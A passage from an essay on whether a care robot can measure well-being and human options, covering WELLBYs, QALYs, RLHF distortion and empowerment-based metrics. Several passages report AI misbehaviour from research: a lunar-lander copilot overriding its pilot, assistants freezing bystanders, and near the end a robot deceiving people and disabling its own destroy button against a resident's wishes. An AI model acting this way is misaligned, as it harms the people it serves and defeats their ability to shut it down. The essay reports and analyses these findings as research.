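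The assumption that people are indifferent between living and dying at 1 is shaky, as the paper acknowledges. A small British study put that point at around 2, which would raise the lower price to £11,693.

A more direct method, which gives a very different answer, is to measure how much extra income raises life satisfaction and work out how much income would make up for losing a point. If money does little for satisfaction, it takes a lot of money to replace a point. On the lowest estimate of the long-run effect of income that the paper considers, a point costs about £80,000, which is more than the official value of a year of healthy life. The paper rejects such prices largely because they are inconsistent with values the government already uses. That is a sensible reason for officials who must add health benefits to other benefits, but it makes £13,000 partly a bookkeeping convention rather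 than simply a finding about what satisfaction is worth.

Using a single price also settles the moral question of how to weigh gains and losses to different people. A loss of 0.7 points for one person is given the same monetary value as a loss of 0.1 points for each of seven people, and a gain of one point has the same value for someone at 3 as for someone at 8. Adding up WELLBYs is therefore utilitarian sum-ranking, with the sum expressed in pounds.

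### A year of healthy life

Health officials use an older unit, the *quality-adjusted life year* or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health. Patients rate their own mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on a scale with five levels. A formula converts the answers into a number, where 1 is full health, 0 is a state as bad as being dead, and negative numbers are states worse than death. According to NICE, the body that advises on which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should fund, researchers derive this formula from the public's views about which aspects of health matter most.

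POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of Helen, who has a long-term illness. Untreated, she would live for three years with a quality-of-life score of 0.61, which makes 1.83 QALYs. With a new treatment, she would live for five years with a score of 0.97, which makes 4.85. The treatment would gain her 3.02 QALYs. If it cost an extra £60,000, each QALY gained would cost just under £20,000. Since April 2026, NICE has used a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so the treatment would count as good value.

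Other parts of government use a higher price. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) reports that the health department used £70,000 per QALY when it valued the health benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco at £417 million. The higher price is meant to reflect what a year of health is worth to society, while NICE's threshold reflects what the NHS would have to give up elsewhere. NICE also multiplies the QALY gains of severely ill patients by 1.2 or 1.7, whereas a utilitarian would add up QALYs without weighting them.

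For a WELLBY, the person scores her own life as a whole, whereas for a QALY she describes only her health, and the general public's views determine how bad that state of health is. If the robot counted only QALYs, it would fully include the pain and lost mobility from a fall, but it would include a locked door only if the lock made the resident anxious or stopped her usual activities.

Combining the units makes the verdict depend on their prices. Suppose the night lock lowers the resident's life satisfaction by 0.3 points for a year, and prevents falls that would cost her 0.05 QALYs on average. At £70,000 per QALY, preventing the falls is worth £3,500. At £13,000 per point, the lost satisfaction costs £3,900, so the robot should leave the door unlocked. At £10,000 per point it costs only £3,000, and the robot should lock the door. (A careful analyst would also have to check that the 0.3 points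 didn't already include the effect of having fewer falls.)

### Stretching the scale

The Treasury guidance acknowledges that studies of life satisfaction usually assume that the steps on the scale are even, so that going from 3 to 4 is as good as going from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change means the same for everybody. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, object that people's answers are only ordered categories, so they justify neither assumption.

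Suppose two people in one town both rate their lives at 5, and two in another town rate theirs at 2 and 7. The first town's mean is 5 and the second's is 4.5, so the first seems happier. But the ratings show only that 7 is better than 5 and that 5 is better than 2. If the steps near the top of the scale are larger than those lower down, the 7 might count as 12. Everyone stays in the same order, but the second town's mean becomes (2 + 12)/2 = 7, and it seems happier than the first. The ranking reverses whenever the 7 counts as more than 8.

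Some comparisons hold under any such stretching. If the scores were 5 and 7 in one town and 2 and 5 in the other, the first town would stay ahead, because both its lower and its higher score are higher than their counterparts. Even this assumes that everyone who gives the same answer is equally happy. In a survey that offers only "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", the people who pick the top answer may differ a great deal in how happy they are.

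Researchers often fill this gap by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that the ranking of two means is then secure only if both curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while group B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Replacing every value *h* by *e* to the power *h* keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. A group with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* then has a mean of *e* to the power (*m* + *s*²/2), which is about 4.5 for A and 6.9 for B. If the group that was ahead also had the larger spread, stretching the bottom of the scale could reverse the order. With transformations of this kind, Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research.

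### How people use the scale

People's scales may be stretched, so defenders of the scores have looked for evidence about how people use them. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) studied what people did after giving a score, using about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia over four decades. The less satisfied people were with their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave later, and the relationship was roughly linear. A single score was also a better predictor than a combined set of social and economic facts about the person.

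So the scores clearly carry information. It is less clear that the steps between them are equal, because the straight line between scores and leaving shows this only if the chance of leaving also rises in a straight line with unhappiness itself. Still, anyone who believes that a 7 really counts as 12 has to explain why two curved relationships, one between scores and unhappiness and the other between unhappiness and leaving, would combine into a nearly straight one.

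In *Happy Times*, Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer (2023) used the time people took to answer. Someone whose feelings fall clearly within one category tends to answer faster than someone close to the boundary with the next. Response times therefore provide information about how feelings vary within a category that the answers alone don't. The usual statistical assumptions failed in some cases, but overall the evidence supported the broad conclusions researchers draw using those assumptions.

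Neither study establishes that Ann's 6 means the same as Ben's. Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, addressed this problem with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone, such as how to rate the life of a particular imaginary person. They found substantial differences in how about 3,350 online workers used the scale. Correcting for these differences changed some standard results but not others.

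Suppose Ann rates two imaginary lives at 4 and 6, and Ben rates the same two lives at 3 and 9. Two points on Ann's scale then equal six on Ben's. A 3-point rise in Ben's score equals a 1-point rise in Ann's, and if Ben rates his own life at 6, he is as well off as Ann would be at 5. Two calibration questions are enough to compare both levels and gains, provided that every point on a person's scale represents the same difference in well-being and that Ann and Ben agree about how good the imaginary lives are. If Ben gave the second life a 9 because it includes a large family, and he cares more about family than Ann does, converting his scores to her scale would remove a real difference between them.

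Scores also depend on how researchers ask. The Treasury guidance warns that people may answer differently if an earlier question has drawn their attention to a topic, and advises against comparing telephone interviews with face-to-face ones. It also recommends choosing a measure that suits the group, such as adults with dementia.

### Comparing one mind with another

Even if Ann and Ben used the scale in the same way, Robbins's doubt that anyone can see into another person's mind would remain. Roberts distinguishes two things that someone with this doubt might mean.

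A comparison of well-being might be meaningless, in which case no evidence could help, or it might be meaningful but unavailable because nobody has the information to make it. Roberts finds meaninglessness more plausible for some comparisons than for others. We can easily understand the claim that Ann is better off than Ben, but it is hard to say what it would mean for her to be exactly three times as well off. A rule has to ignore meaningless comparisons, so the theorems about which rules remain possible apply in full, but it can use estimates of comparisons that are merely unavailable.

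One way to estimate a person's well-being is to ask what income would leave her as well off as she is now if she were in some standard situation, such as good health. Suppose Ann has £25,000 a year and a painful illness, and would be just as well off healthy on £15,000. Ben is healthy and has £18,000. On this measure, Ben is better off by £3,000. Ann's £15,000 depends only on her own preferences, but the comparison with Ben rests on the conjecture that two healthy people with the same income are equally well off. Sen's "pleasure-wizard", who gets unusually great pleasure from any given income, is a counterexample, though perhaps not a common one.

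Roberts adds that once income and health count as evidence of well-being, we should drop Arrow's demand that a rule handle every possible combination, however implausible.

The British government makes a similar conjecture when it weights money by the recipients' income. HM Treasury's formula divides the national median income by the recipients' median income and raises the result to the power 1.3, an exponent based on a review of international evidence. For households on half the national median, the weight is 2 to the power 1.3, or about 2.5, so an extra £100 for them counts as about £250. Officials must also show the unweighted figures, so a reader who shares Robbins's doubt can ignore the weights.

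Roberts also suggests attaching probabilities to the possible comparisons. One could then rank alternatives by the expected total of well-being, or rank them only when one total is very likely to be larger. These two rules can conflict. Suppose a change makes Ann gain 2 of her units and Ben lose 1 of his. There is a 45 per cent chance that Ben's unit is worth half of Ann's, a 45 per cent chance that the two are equal, and a 10 per cent chance that Ben's is worth 15 of hers. It is then 90 per cent likely that Ann gains more than Ben loses. But in Ann's units, Ben's expected loss is 0.225 + 0.45 + 1.5 = 2.175, which is more than her gain, so the change lowers the expected total.

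In Ben's units, however, Ann's expected gain is about 2.7 and Ben's loss is 1, so the expected total favours the change. The facts about Ann and Ben are the same, but the answer depends on whose units we hold fixed when averaging, and the probabilities don't determine whose units to use. Ranking alternatives only when one is very likely to be better avoids this problem but leaves close cases unranked.

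### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Companies that train chatbots on people's preferences need to combine the wishes of users who disagree. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers and pick the better one. A statistical model turns their picks into a score for each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A pick shows which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to her. A user who picks an answer because it might save her job counts the same as one who picks it for its layout.

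Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this can cost users on average. They assume that people sometimes pick the answer they like less, and do so more often when the difference is small. If *u*(*x*) is the value of answer *x* to a user, between 0 and 1, the probability that she picks *x* over *y* is:

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)]))

The number *β* sets how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. If *β* is 5, a user for whom *x* is better by 0.2 picks it 73 per cent of the time, and a user for whom it is better by 1 picks it 99 per cent. The second user's preference is five times as strong, but it raises the probability of picking *x* above 50 per cent by only about twice as much.

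If one person made the same comparison many times, these percentages would reveal the strength of her preference. But most people make only a few comparisons, and training pools everyone's picks. Suppose *β* is 10 and there are 1,000 users. For 316 of them, answer *a* is worth 1 and every other answer is worth nothing. For the remaining 684, *a* is worth nothing and every other answer is worth 0.1. When *a* competes with any other answer, it gets nearly all of the 316 votes and about 27 per cent of the 684, or 500 in total. The other answers tie with one another because nobody prefers any of them to the rest. Every comparison therefore comes out even, so nobody could tell from the results that *a* is worth 0.316 to the average user and each of the others only 0.068.

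Gölz and colleagues define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average divided by the average the method achieves. In the example, choosing one of the other answers gives a distortion of about 4.6. They prove that if each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion much below *β*/2, which is 5 here, however many users take part. The same limit applies when users make several comparisons each, for every method that gives little weight to an answer that loses all its head-to-head contests, as most respected voting rules do.

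RLHF does worse than this limit. It scores answers as if one person had made all the picks, which ranks them in the same order as a Borda count. When *β* is large, its worst-case distortion is between about *β* and about *β*²/4. *Nash learning from human feedback* instead looks for a mixture of answers that would win at least half the votes, on average, against any other mixture. Its distortion never exceeds the limit of about *β*/2.

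Companies also limit how much training can change a chatbot's behaviour. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this limit, but RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. Suppose *β* is again 10. For 2 users in 10,000, answer *b* is worth 1 and the other answers are worth nothing. For everyone else, *b* is worth nothing, *a* is worth 0.1 and *c* is worth 1. People compare *a* or *b* with *c* tens of thousands of times for every time they compare *a* with *b*. Both nearly always lose to *c*, but *b* loses slightly less often because a few users strongly prefer it, so it gets a higher score than *a*. If the original chatbot hardly ever gave answer *c*, training can't make *c* common and instead moves the chatbot towards *b*, even though *a* is worth 500 times as much on average.

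These are worst cases, and the last one is quite contrived because in it people rarely compare the answers that the chatbot tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when people compare typical answers from the original chatbot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a more favourable assessment from the same year, "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

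The bounds also take for granted that we can compare users. Everyone's values lie between 0 and 1, and *β* is the same for all. If Ann picks carelessly and Ben carefully, a model that assumes a common *β* will treat her preferences as weaker than his, even if they are equally strong. (It also assumes that people prefer what is better for them and not, say, what flatters them.)

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions other methods for users who disagree, ranging from MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to help the worst-off group, to personalisation. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) also looks at groups of users. But we can't tell from pairwise choices which group is worst off, because adding the same amount to all of a user's values doesn't change how likely she is to make each choice. Personalisation avoids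 comparisons between users, as long as each can have her own answer. It wouldn't help a robot whose decision about the front door affects both the resident and her daughter.

### Estimating well-being with a language model

A machine might estimate people's well-being from other information about them instead of asking them. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, tested four leading models against survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models captured broad patterns, such as the links between well-being and income or health, but were less accurate for countries that are poorly represented in their training data. In an experiment, the models seemed to rely more on similar wording than on an understanding of the concepts. Giving them research findings from the underrepresented settings helped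 considerably but didn't eliminate the gap in accuracy.

Such a test can only show how well a model predicts the number a person would give. If Ann and Ben use the scale differently, even a perfect prediction of both scores would not show which of them is better off. The estimates are also least reliable for people who differ from others with the same profile. A model could use the resident's age, health and income to estimate how satisfied women like her usually are. To estimate how much the locked door lowers her well-being, it would also need information on whether she has taken night walks all her life.

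## Whether a machine can compute how its actions change people's options

A robot can work out whether the resident is able to take a night walk even if it doesn't know how she feels about night walks. It needs a *world model*, which represents the possible states of the house and its surroundings, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. With a good enough model, it could compare what she can do when the door is locked and when it is unlocked. The difficulty is turning that comparison into a number without bringing back the problems of counting options.

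### Empowerment

The best-known measure comes from research on animals and robots. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted one standard to replace separate measures of success, such as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status or a person's bank balance. They thought that having more of any of these goods opens up more options. But the number of actions someone can perform is a poor measure of control, because two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions.

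Their solution comes from the theory of communication. They treat an action as a message sent into the world and the state that follows as the message received. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*′) over all ways of choosing actions

Here *A* is the action, *S*′ is the later state, and *I* is their *mutual information*, the average number of bits we learn about one from observing the other. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it into two parts:

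*I*(*A*; *S*′) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *A*)

*H* stands for entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. *H*(*S*′) is large if a person's actions lead to many different states. *H*(*S*′ | *A*) is large if the state remains hard to predict even when we know which action she took.

If each of *k* actions leads with certainty to a different state, empowerment is log₂ *k* bits. A resident who can go to bed, sit in the kitchen or watch television has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment. Adding the option of a walk raises this to 2 bits. When outcomes are certain, empowerment therefore ranks sets of options exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule does.

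The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a faulty panel has two buttons, and each turns on either the hall light or the kitchen light at random. Pressing a button always affects the house, but the resident has no control over which light comes on. The variety of outcomes is 1 bit, and the unpredictability that remains after she chooses a button is also 1 bit, so her empowerment is 0. If each button turned on its intended light nine times out of ten, her empowerment would be about 0.53 bits.

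Klyubin and colleagues measured the later state by what the agent can sense, so Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure both of control and of the ability to perceive it. Empowerment doesn't measure usefulness. An animal in a permanently dark place would gain empowerment from being able to produce a flash that it could see, even if the flash did nothing else for it. The forty films raise the same problem, because a locked house with forty new films scores log₂ 43, about 5.4 bits.

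### Whose options?

AI safety researchers began to penalise lost options for a different reason, which was to stop machines from causing side effects. *Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises a machine for making states harder to reach than they would have been in some baseline. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, penalises a machine for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals.

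Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that both methods take the machine's perspective and don't measure what people can do. If the robot locks the front door and keeps the key, it can still reach the garden and pursue its own goals as well as before, but the resident can't get out. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add that a state may remain reachable only because somebody else brings it about. If the robot wheels the resident into the garden every day at ten, she can reach the garden, but her actions don't affect when she goes.

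### From possible goals to individual power

Heitzig and Potham, inspired by Sen's capability approach, built a measure of human power in several steps, deriving as much of it as they could from explicit conditions.

The method starts with a list of goals a person might have. Each goal is the set of states in which it counts as attained, such as all the states in which she is outdoors. Every state must belong to at least one goal on the list. The robot has no beliefs about which goal she has.

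For each goal *g*, the robot then estimates how the person would act if she had that goal, and calculates her capability *C*(*g*):

- *C*(*g*) = 1 if the goal is already attained;
- otherwise, *C*(*g*) = *γ* × the expected value of *C*(*g*) one step later, or 0 if there are no further steps.

The discount *γ* lies between 0 and 1, so *C*(*g*) is the probability that she attains the goal, reduced for delay. If *γ* is 0.95 and she has an 80 per cent chance of getting outdoors in two steps, *C* is 0.95² × 0.8, or about 0.72. The conditions only partly determine this formula. One condition is that *C* must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, but many formulas satisfy them all, and Heitzig and Potham say that they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

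A person's *individual power*, in bits, combines her capabilities:

*I* = log₂ (sum of *C*(*g*)^*ζ* over all goals)

Here the conditions do most of the work:

- The labels of goals don't matter, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations has no effect on how they compare. With continuity, this forces a sum with one term per goal.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, so a capability of 0 contributes 0.
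- Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Each term must therefore rise faster and faster as *C* rises.
- Delaying all goals equally doesn't change how situations compare. This leaves only powers of *C*, with *ζ* greater than 1.
- If a person acts in two unconnected situations at once, her power is the sum of her power in each. This forces the logarithm.

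Heitzig and Potham recommend setting *ζ* to 2. Two certain goals then give log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit, while four goals with a probability of 0.5 each give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. (These sums ignore discounting and leave out any goal she has already attained. Because every state belongs to some goal, the full sum is never below 1 and her power is never negative.)

Their main argument for setting *ζ* to 2 is symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of *k* outcomes at will has log₂ *k* bits of power. If chance alone picks the outcome, she has (1 − *ζ*) log₂ *k* bits, which is the negative of that amount when *ζ* is 2. The symmetry is neat but a weak reason to prefer 2 to 3, and the choice can change a verdict. Three goals with a probability of 0.6 each amount to more power than one certain goal if *ζ* is 2 (3 × 0.36 = 1.08), but to less if *ζ* is 3 (3 × 0.216 ≈ 0.65).

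### From one person to many, and from now to later

The robot next combines everybody's individual power into an aggregate *P*:

*P* = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−*ξI*) over all people)

The parameter *ξ* sets the aversion to inequality. If *ξ* is 1, two people with 3 bits each have an aggregate of −log₂ (1/8 + 1/8) = 2. If one has 1 bit and the other 5, the total is still 6 bits, but the aggregate is −log₂ (1/2 + 1/32), or about 0.91.

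This form follows from conditions like those for individual power and two about fairness. Adding an all-powerful person must not change the aggregate, and moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one must increase it. One can replace the second fairness condition with the requirement that some losses to one person are so great that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

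The conditions permit any *ξ* above 0, so 1 is allowed. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to other people can compensate for taking one person from 1 bit to 0 if those others also start with 1 bit and number at most 2^*ξ* − 1. With *ξ* = 1, this protects a person's last choice between two certain goals against any gain to one other person, but not against gains to two others who both rise above 2 bits. With *ξ* = 0.5, one other person's rise from 1 bit to just over 2.5 outweighs her loss. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets out an earlier version of the measure and recommends a *ξ* of at least 1 to protect a person's last bit of power, and anyone who wants that protection still needs this minimum.

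Oddly, the aggregate also falls when a person is added, if everyone else's power stays the same. It is 3 for one person with 3 bits and 2 for two people with 3 bits each. A birth would therefore count as a loss unless it increased other people's power. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics when the measure is applied on a very large scale.

*Long-term power* *L* covers the future:

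*L* = −log₂ *E*[(sum over future times *t* of *δ*^*t* × 2^(−*ηP*ₜ))^*ρ*]

*E* is the average over the ways the future might go, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the robot's own discount. The term 2^(−*ηP*ₜ) is large when people have little power, so a period of severe disempowerment is hard to make up for later. For both time and uncertainty, the conditions allow three kinds of formula, which are neutral about, favour or penalise an uneven spread of power. Heitzig and Potham choose the kind that penalises it, which requires *η* and *ρ* to be above 0. If *ρ* is 1, the robot can calculate *L* step by step, backwards from the end.

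The robot is more likely to choose actions with higher long-term power, but it doesn't always choose the one with the most. Heitzig and Potham avoid strict maximisation because the world model may be wrong and their formula probably misses some aspects of power.

### The locked door again

To apply this at the locked door, the robot needs a world model, a list of possible goals, and a model of how the resident would act if she had each one. It doesn't need to identify her actual goals. In *assistance games*, the main alternative in this field, the machine learns a person's goals from her behaviour. Heitzig and Potham think this is unreliable because goals change and different goals can explain the same behaviour.

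Suppose the resident is in the kitchen, and can certainly stay there, go to bed or watch television. There are two more goals on the list, being outdoors and being outdoors alone. If the robot unlocks the door and stays behind, she gets out 80 per cent of the time, because she sometimes forgets where she was going. If it comes along, she gets out 95 per cent of the time but is never alone. With *ζ* = 2 and no discounting, her power is:

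| What the robot does | Sum of squared capabilities | Power | Power if "outdoors alone" is not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the door locked | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Unlocks it and goes with her | 3 + 0.90 | 1.96 bits | 1.96 bits |
| Unlocks it and stays behind | 3 + 0.64 + 0.64 | 2.10 bits | 1.86 bits |

Whether the robot should go with her depends on whether someone listed solitude as a goal, but unlocking the door is better than locking it either way.

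The risk of a fall counts through its effect on her long-term power. Suppose a bad fall would leave her unable to do anything but stay in bed, so that her power would be 0 from then on. With *ξ*, *η* and *ρ* all set to 1, the term the robot adds up for each period is 1/3 with the door locked, 1/4.28 with it unlocked and the robot staying behind, and 1 after a fall. If locking the door prevents all falls, it is better only if she would otherwise expect to spend more than about 13 per cent of her discounted future in bed after a fall. Pain counts in this calculation only where it stops her from attaining goals.

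The daughter's worry doesn't either, unless it keeps her from doing things. Even then, it would have little effect on the aggregate. If the daughter has 10 bits and the resident has 2, the aggregate is 1.99, and halving the number of goals the daughter can attain would lower it by less than 0.01.

The forty films no longer automatically outweigh the unlocked door, because the measure allows for human error. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who tends to pick the option that serves her goal but sometimes picks another by mistake. Her power is greatest with 19 options if she is 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any given wrong one, and with 6 if she is only 7 times as likely. In the first case, the locked house with 43 options still gives her more power than an unlocked one with 4 (2.2 bits against 1.6). In the second, the unlocked house gives her much more power, because with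 43 options she would too often pick a wrong one. So the robot keeps the door locked for a competent resident and opens it for a confused one, which is unlikely to be what anyone intended.

Allowing for error gives a more sensible result when the robot takes orders. Heitzig and Potham suppose that a person gives the wrong command, or the wrong answer when asked to confirm it, 10 per cent of the time. With *γ* = 0.99, her capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice. The robot should therefore ask the resident once whether she really wants to go out, and open the door if she says yes, whereas a robot that maximised her empowerment in the original sense would have no reason to ask.

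### Assistants that raise empowerment

Nobody has tested Heitzig and Potham's full measure on a robot with real people, and they leave large-scale estimation to later work. Most experiments have used simpler substitutes for empowerment. Some people are very enthusiastic about the general idea. The online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, for example, describes an agent that optimises only for other people's empowerment as the pure form of friendly AI.

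In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues gave an assistant an extra reward for the human's empowerment. Empowerment is measured as a channel capacity, which is hard to calculate, so they estimated it from how widely the final states varied when the human's actions were random. In one test, a human pilot and an AI copilot shared control of a lunar lander in a video game. A moderate reward for empowerment was meant to help the pilot land without crashing. When the reward was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, which kept every landing place available but stopped the pilot from landing.

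Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues measured another agent's options by the variety of states it could reach. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a method that scales better, replacing capacity with *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between what a person actually does and what follows. This is much easier to estimate because it requires no search for the maximum, but it measures the influence a person exercises rather than the influence available to her. A resident who always goes to bed at ten has almost no effective empowerment at that hour, even if all the doors are open.

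Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this approach to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Typing predictable code gives the programmer little effective empowerment, so the researchers trained an assistant to complete predictable code and stop where the next real choice begins. For each example, the assistant learned to write the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability. Training used attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems and no human ratings.

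They first tested the method with another language model, Gemma 3 27B, acting as the programmer. On 554 problems, Gemma solved more than twice as many at the first attempt with their best-known assistant, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, as with the strongest alternative. Then 18 people each worked on a programming problem with two assistants, without knowing which was which. The alternative was the same model without the special training, limited to short suggestions.

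| | Trained to empower | Untrained, length limited |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The participants clearly liked the trained assistant better, although the difference in how relevant they found the suggestions, 61 per cent to 39, could have been chance. It is less clear whether they liked it because it empowered them. The assistant interrupted less and wrote about half as much each time, and one designed only to be brief might have pleased them too. In the simulated tests, alternatives with even shorter suggestions did worse, which suggests that brevity isn't the whole explanation. But the training used predictability, which only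 puts an upper limit on effective empowerment. For example, a programmer's choice of a variable's name may be very hard to predict but have no effect on what the program does.

### Helping one person at another's expense

These assistants all served one person, but Yang and colleagues also studied the effect on a bystander. In their simulations, a user and a bystander each try to reach goals on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, while an assistant learns to help the user. One kind learns to increase the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and another infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. In each of 400 random layouts, Yang and colleagues checked whether the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

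| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses, empowering assistant | Bystander loses, goal-inferring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only in the last two rows. Goal-inferring assistants often froze the bystander, perhaps because a moving bystander got in the user's way. Empowering assistants had less reason to do this, because their calculations assumed that the bystander would move at random, but they harmed the bystander in other ways. One moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no use for that corner.

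If the daughter is the robot's user, the resident is the bystander. Unlocking the door at night adds little to what the daughter can do, so a robot that served only her empowerment could leave it locked without intending to confine anyone.

Yang and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding the two people's empowerment together. Among 106 layouts where the empowering assistant had made the bystander worse off, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals. A simple sum weights both people equally, whereas Heitzig and Potham's aggregate would give more weight to whoever had less power. That would favour the resident over the daughter, but it requires the robot to model everyone its actions might affect.

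### Influence over the wrong things

Empowerment leaves out goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. In its example, a person has three turns and might have any of four goals, and a robot can offer her one of two interfaces.

The first is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. On each turn she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8³ = 512 histories and 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets her attain any of the four goals on any of the three turns, or do nothing, which gives 13 histories and about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the board, and she could attain none of her goals. With more switches or more turns, the gap in empowerment grows without limit.

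Empowerment fails in a different way when controls are rewired. Suppose the front-door button now turns on the television, and the television button opens the door. The resident's empowerment stays the same, because each button still has its own reliable effect. But if she doesn't know about the change, she will turn on the television when she tries to go out. Heitzig and Potham's measure would fall in this case, provided the robot modelled her behaviour accurately.

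These examples are extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal and no buttons were scrambled, which favoured agreement. Even so, the rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on individual power averaged only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers don't claim that any of these measures is safe for a machine to maximise on its own.

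### Which goals go on the list

Adding goals removes the worst of these problems, but the result then depends on which goals are listed. Under the condition that labels don't matter, watching a particular film counts as much as seeing one's daughter. Heitzig and Potham defend this neutrality by arguing that a robot shouldn't have to guess which goals matter to a person. They suggest taking the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would at least leave out flipping useless switches. They also mention a compromise in which the robot gives each goal a probability and updates it as it learns about the person. The robot could then give less weight to the forty films, but the measure would depend on beliefs about the person's actual goals, which it was designed to avoid.

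The result also depends on how finely the designers divide the world into goals. If "in the garden" is one goal, a resident who can attain it and three others has 2 bits. If the designers make ten spots in the garden separate goals, she has log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, though her life hasn't changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals have many more variations than others, and that this could distort the measure or allow manipulation. A robot that could influence the list of goals might raise its score by adding easy ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a companion paper examines this problem and a possible fix.

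Heitzig and Potham propose making every state of the world model a goal, instead of keeping a separate list. That leaves no list to tamper with, but someone could still tamper with the states. In their 2025 paper, they had rejected single states as goals for a related reason. Such a list works badly when someone refines the world model. They warn in the 2026 paper that the choice of how much detail to include in the model could lead to "wishful thinking", in which a robot relies on a convenient but inaccurate picture of what people can do. Carter had the same difficulty choosing the cell size for his grid, and an engineer has no better basis for choosing the level of detail.

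### Options to do harm

Being able to hurt someone also counts as power. Heitzig and Potham reply that harm usually reduces somebody's power later. A robot deciding whether to give the resident the key to the medicine cabinet would weigh what she could do with it against the chance that she would poison herself and lose all her other options. Its aversion to inequality would make it even more reluctant to give her the means to harm others. Their claim about harm is a hypothesis, and it covers only harms that reduce what people can do, so a cruel remark that spoils somebody's evening but leaves all her options open would not count.

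The robot might also do harm itself. Heitzig and Potham expect that it could sometimes give people false beliefs about one another, if those beliefs helped them coordinate and so attain more goals. They suggest adding a penalty for such deception. In a simplified model with two buttons, they also find that the robot would usually let a person pause it but would disable the button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. If the resident wanted to get rid of the robot for good, it would therefore have an incentive to prevent her from achieving that goal.

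## Whether the facts can be obtained and processed in time

Any calculation of the resident's options starts from a world model, which someone or something has to fill with facts such as whether the front step is icy, how often she falls and what she has agreed to. The resident is already standing at the door, so the robot may have only a minute to find and process these facts. Researchers have been writing programs that judge actions since the early 2000s, but most of these programs avoided the difficulty because people gave them the facts.

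### Who supplied the inputs

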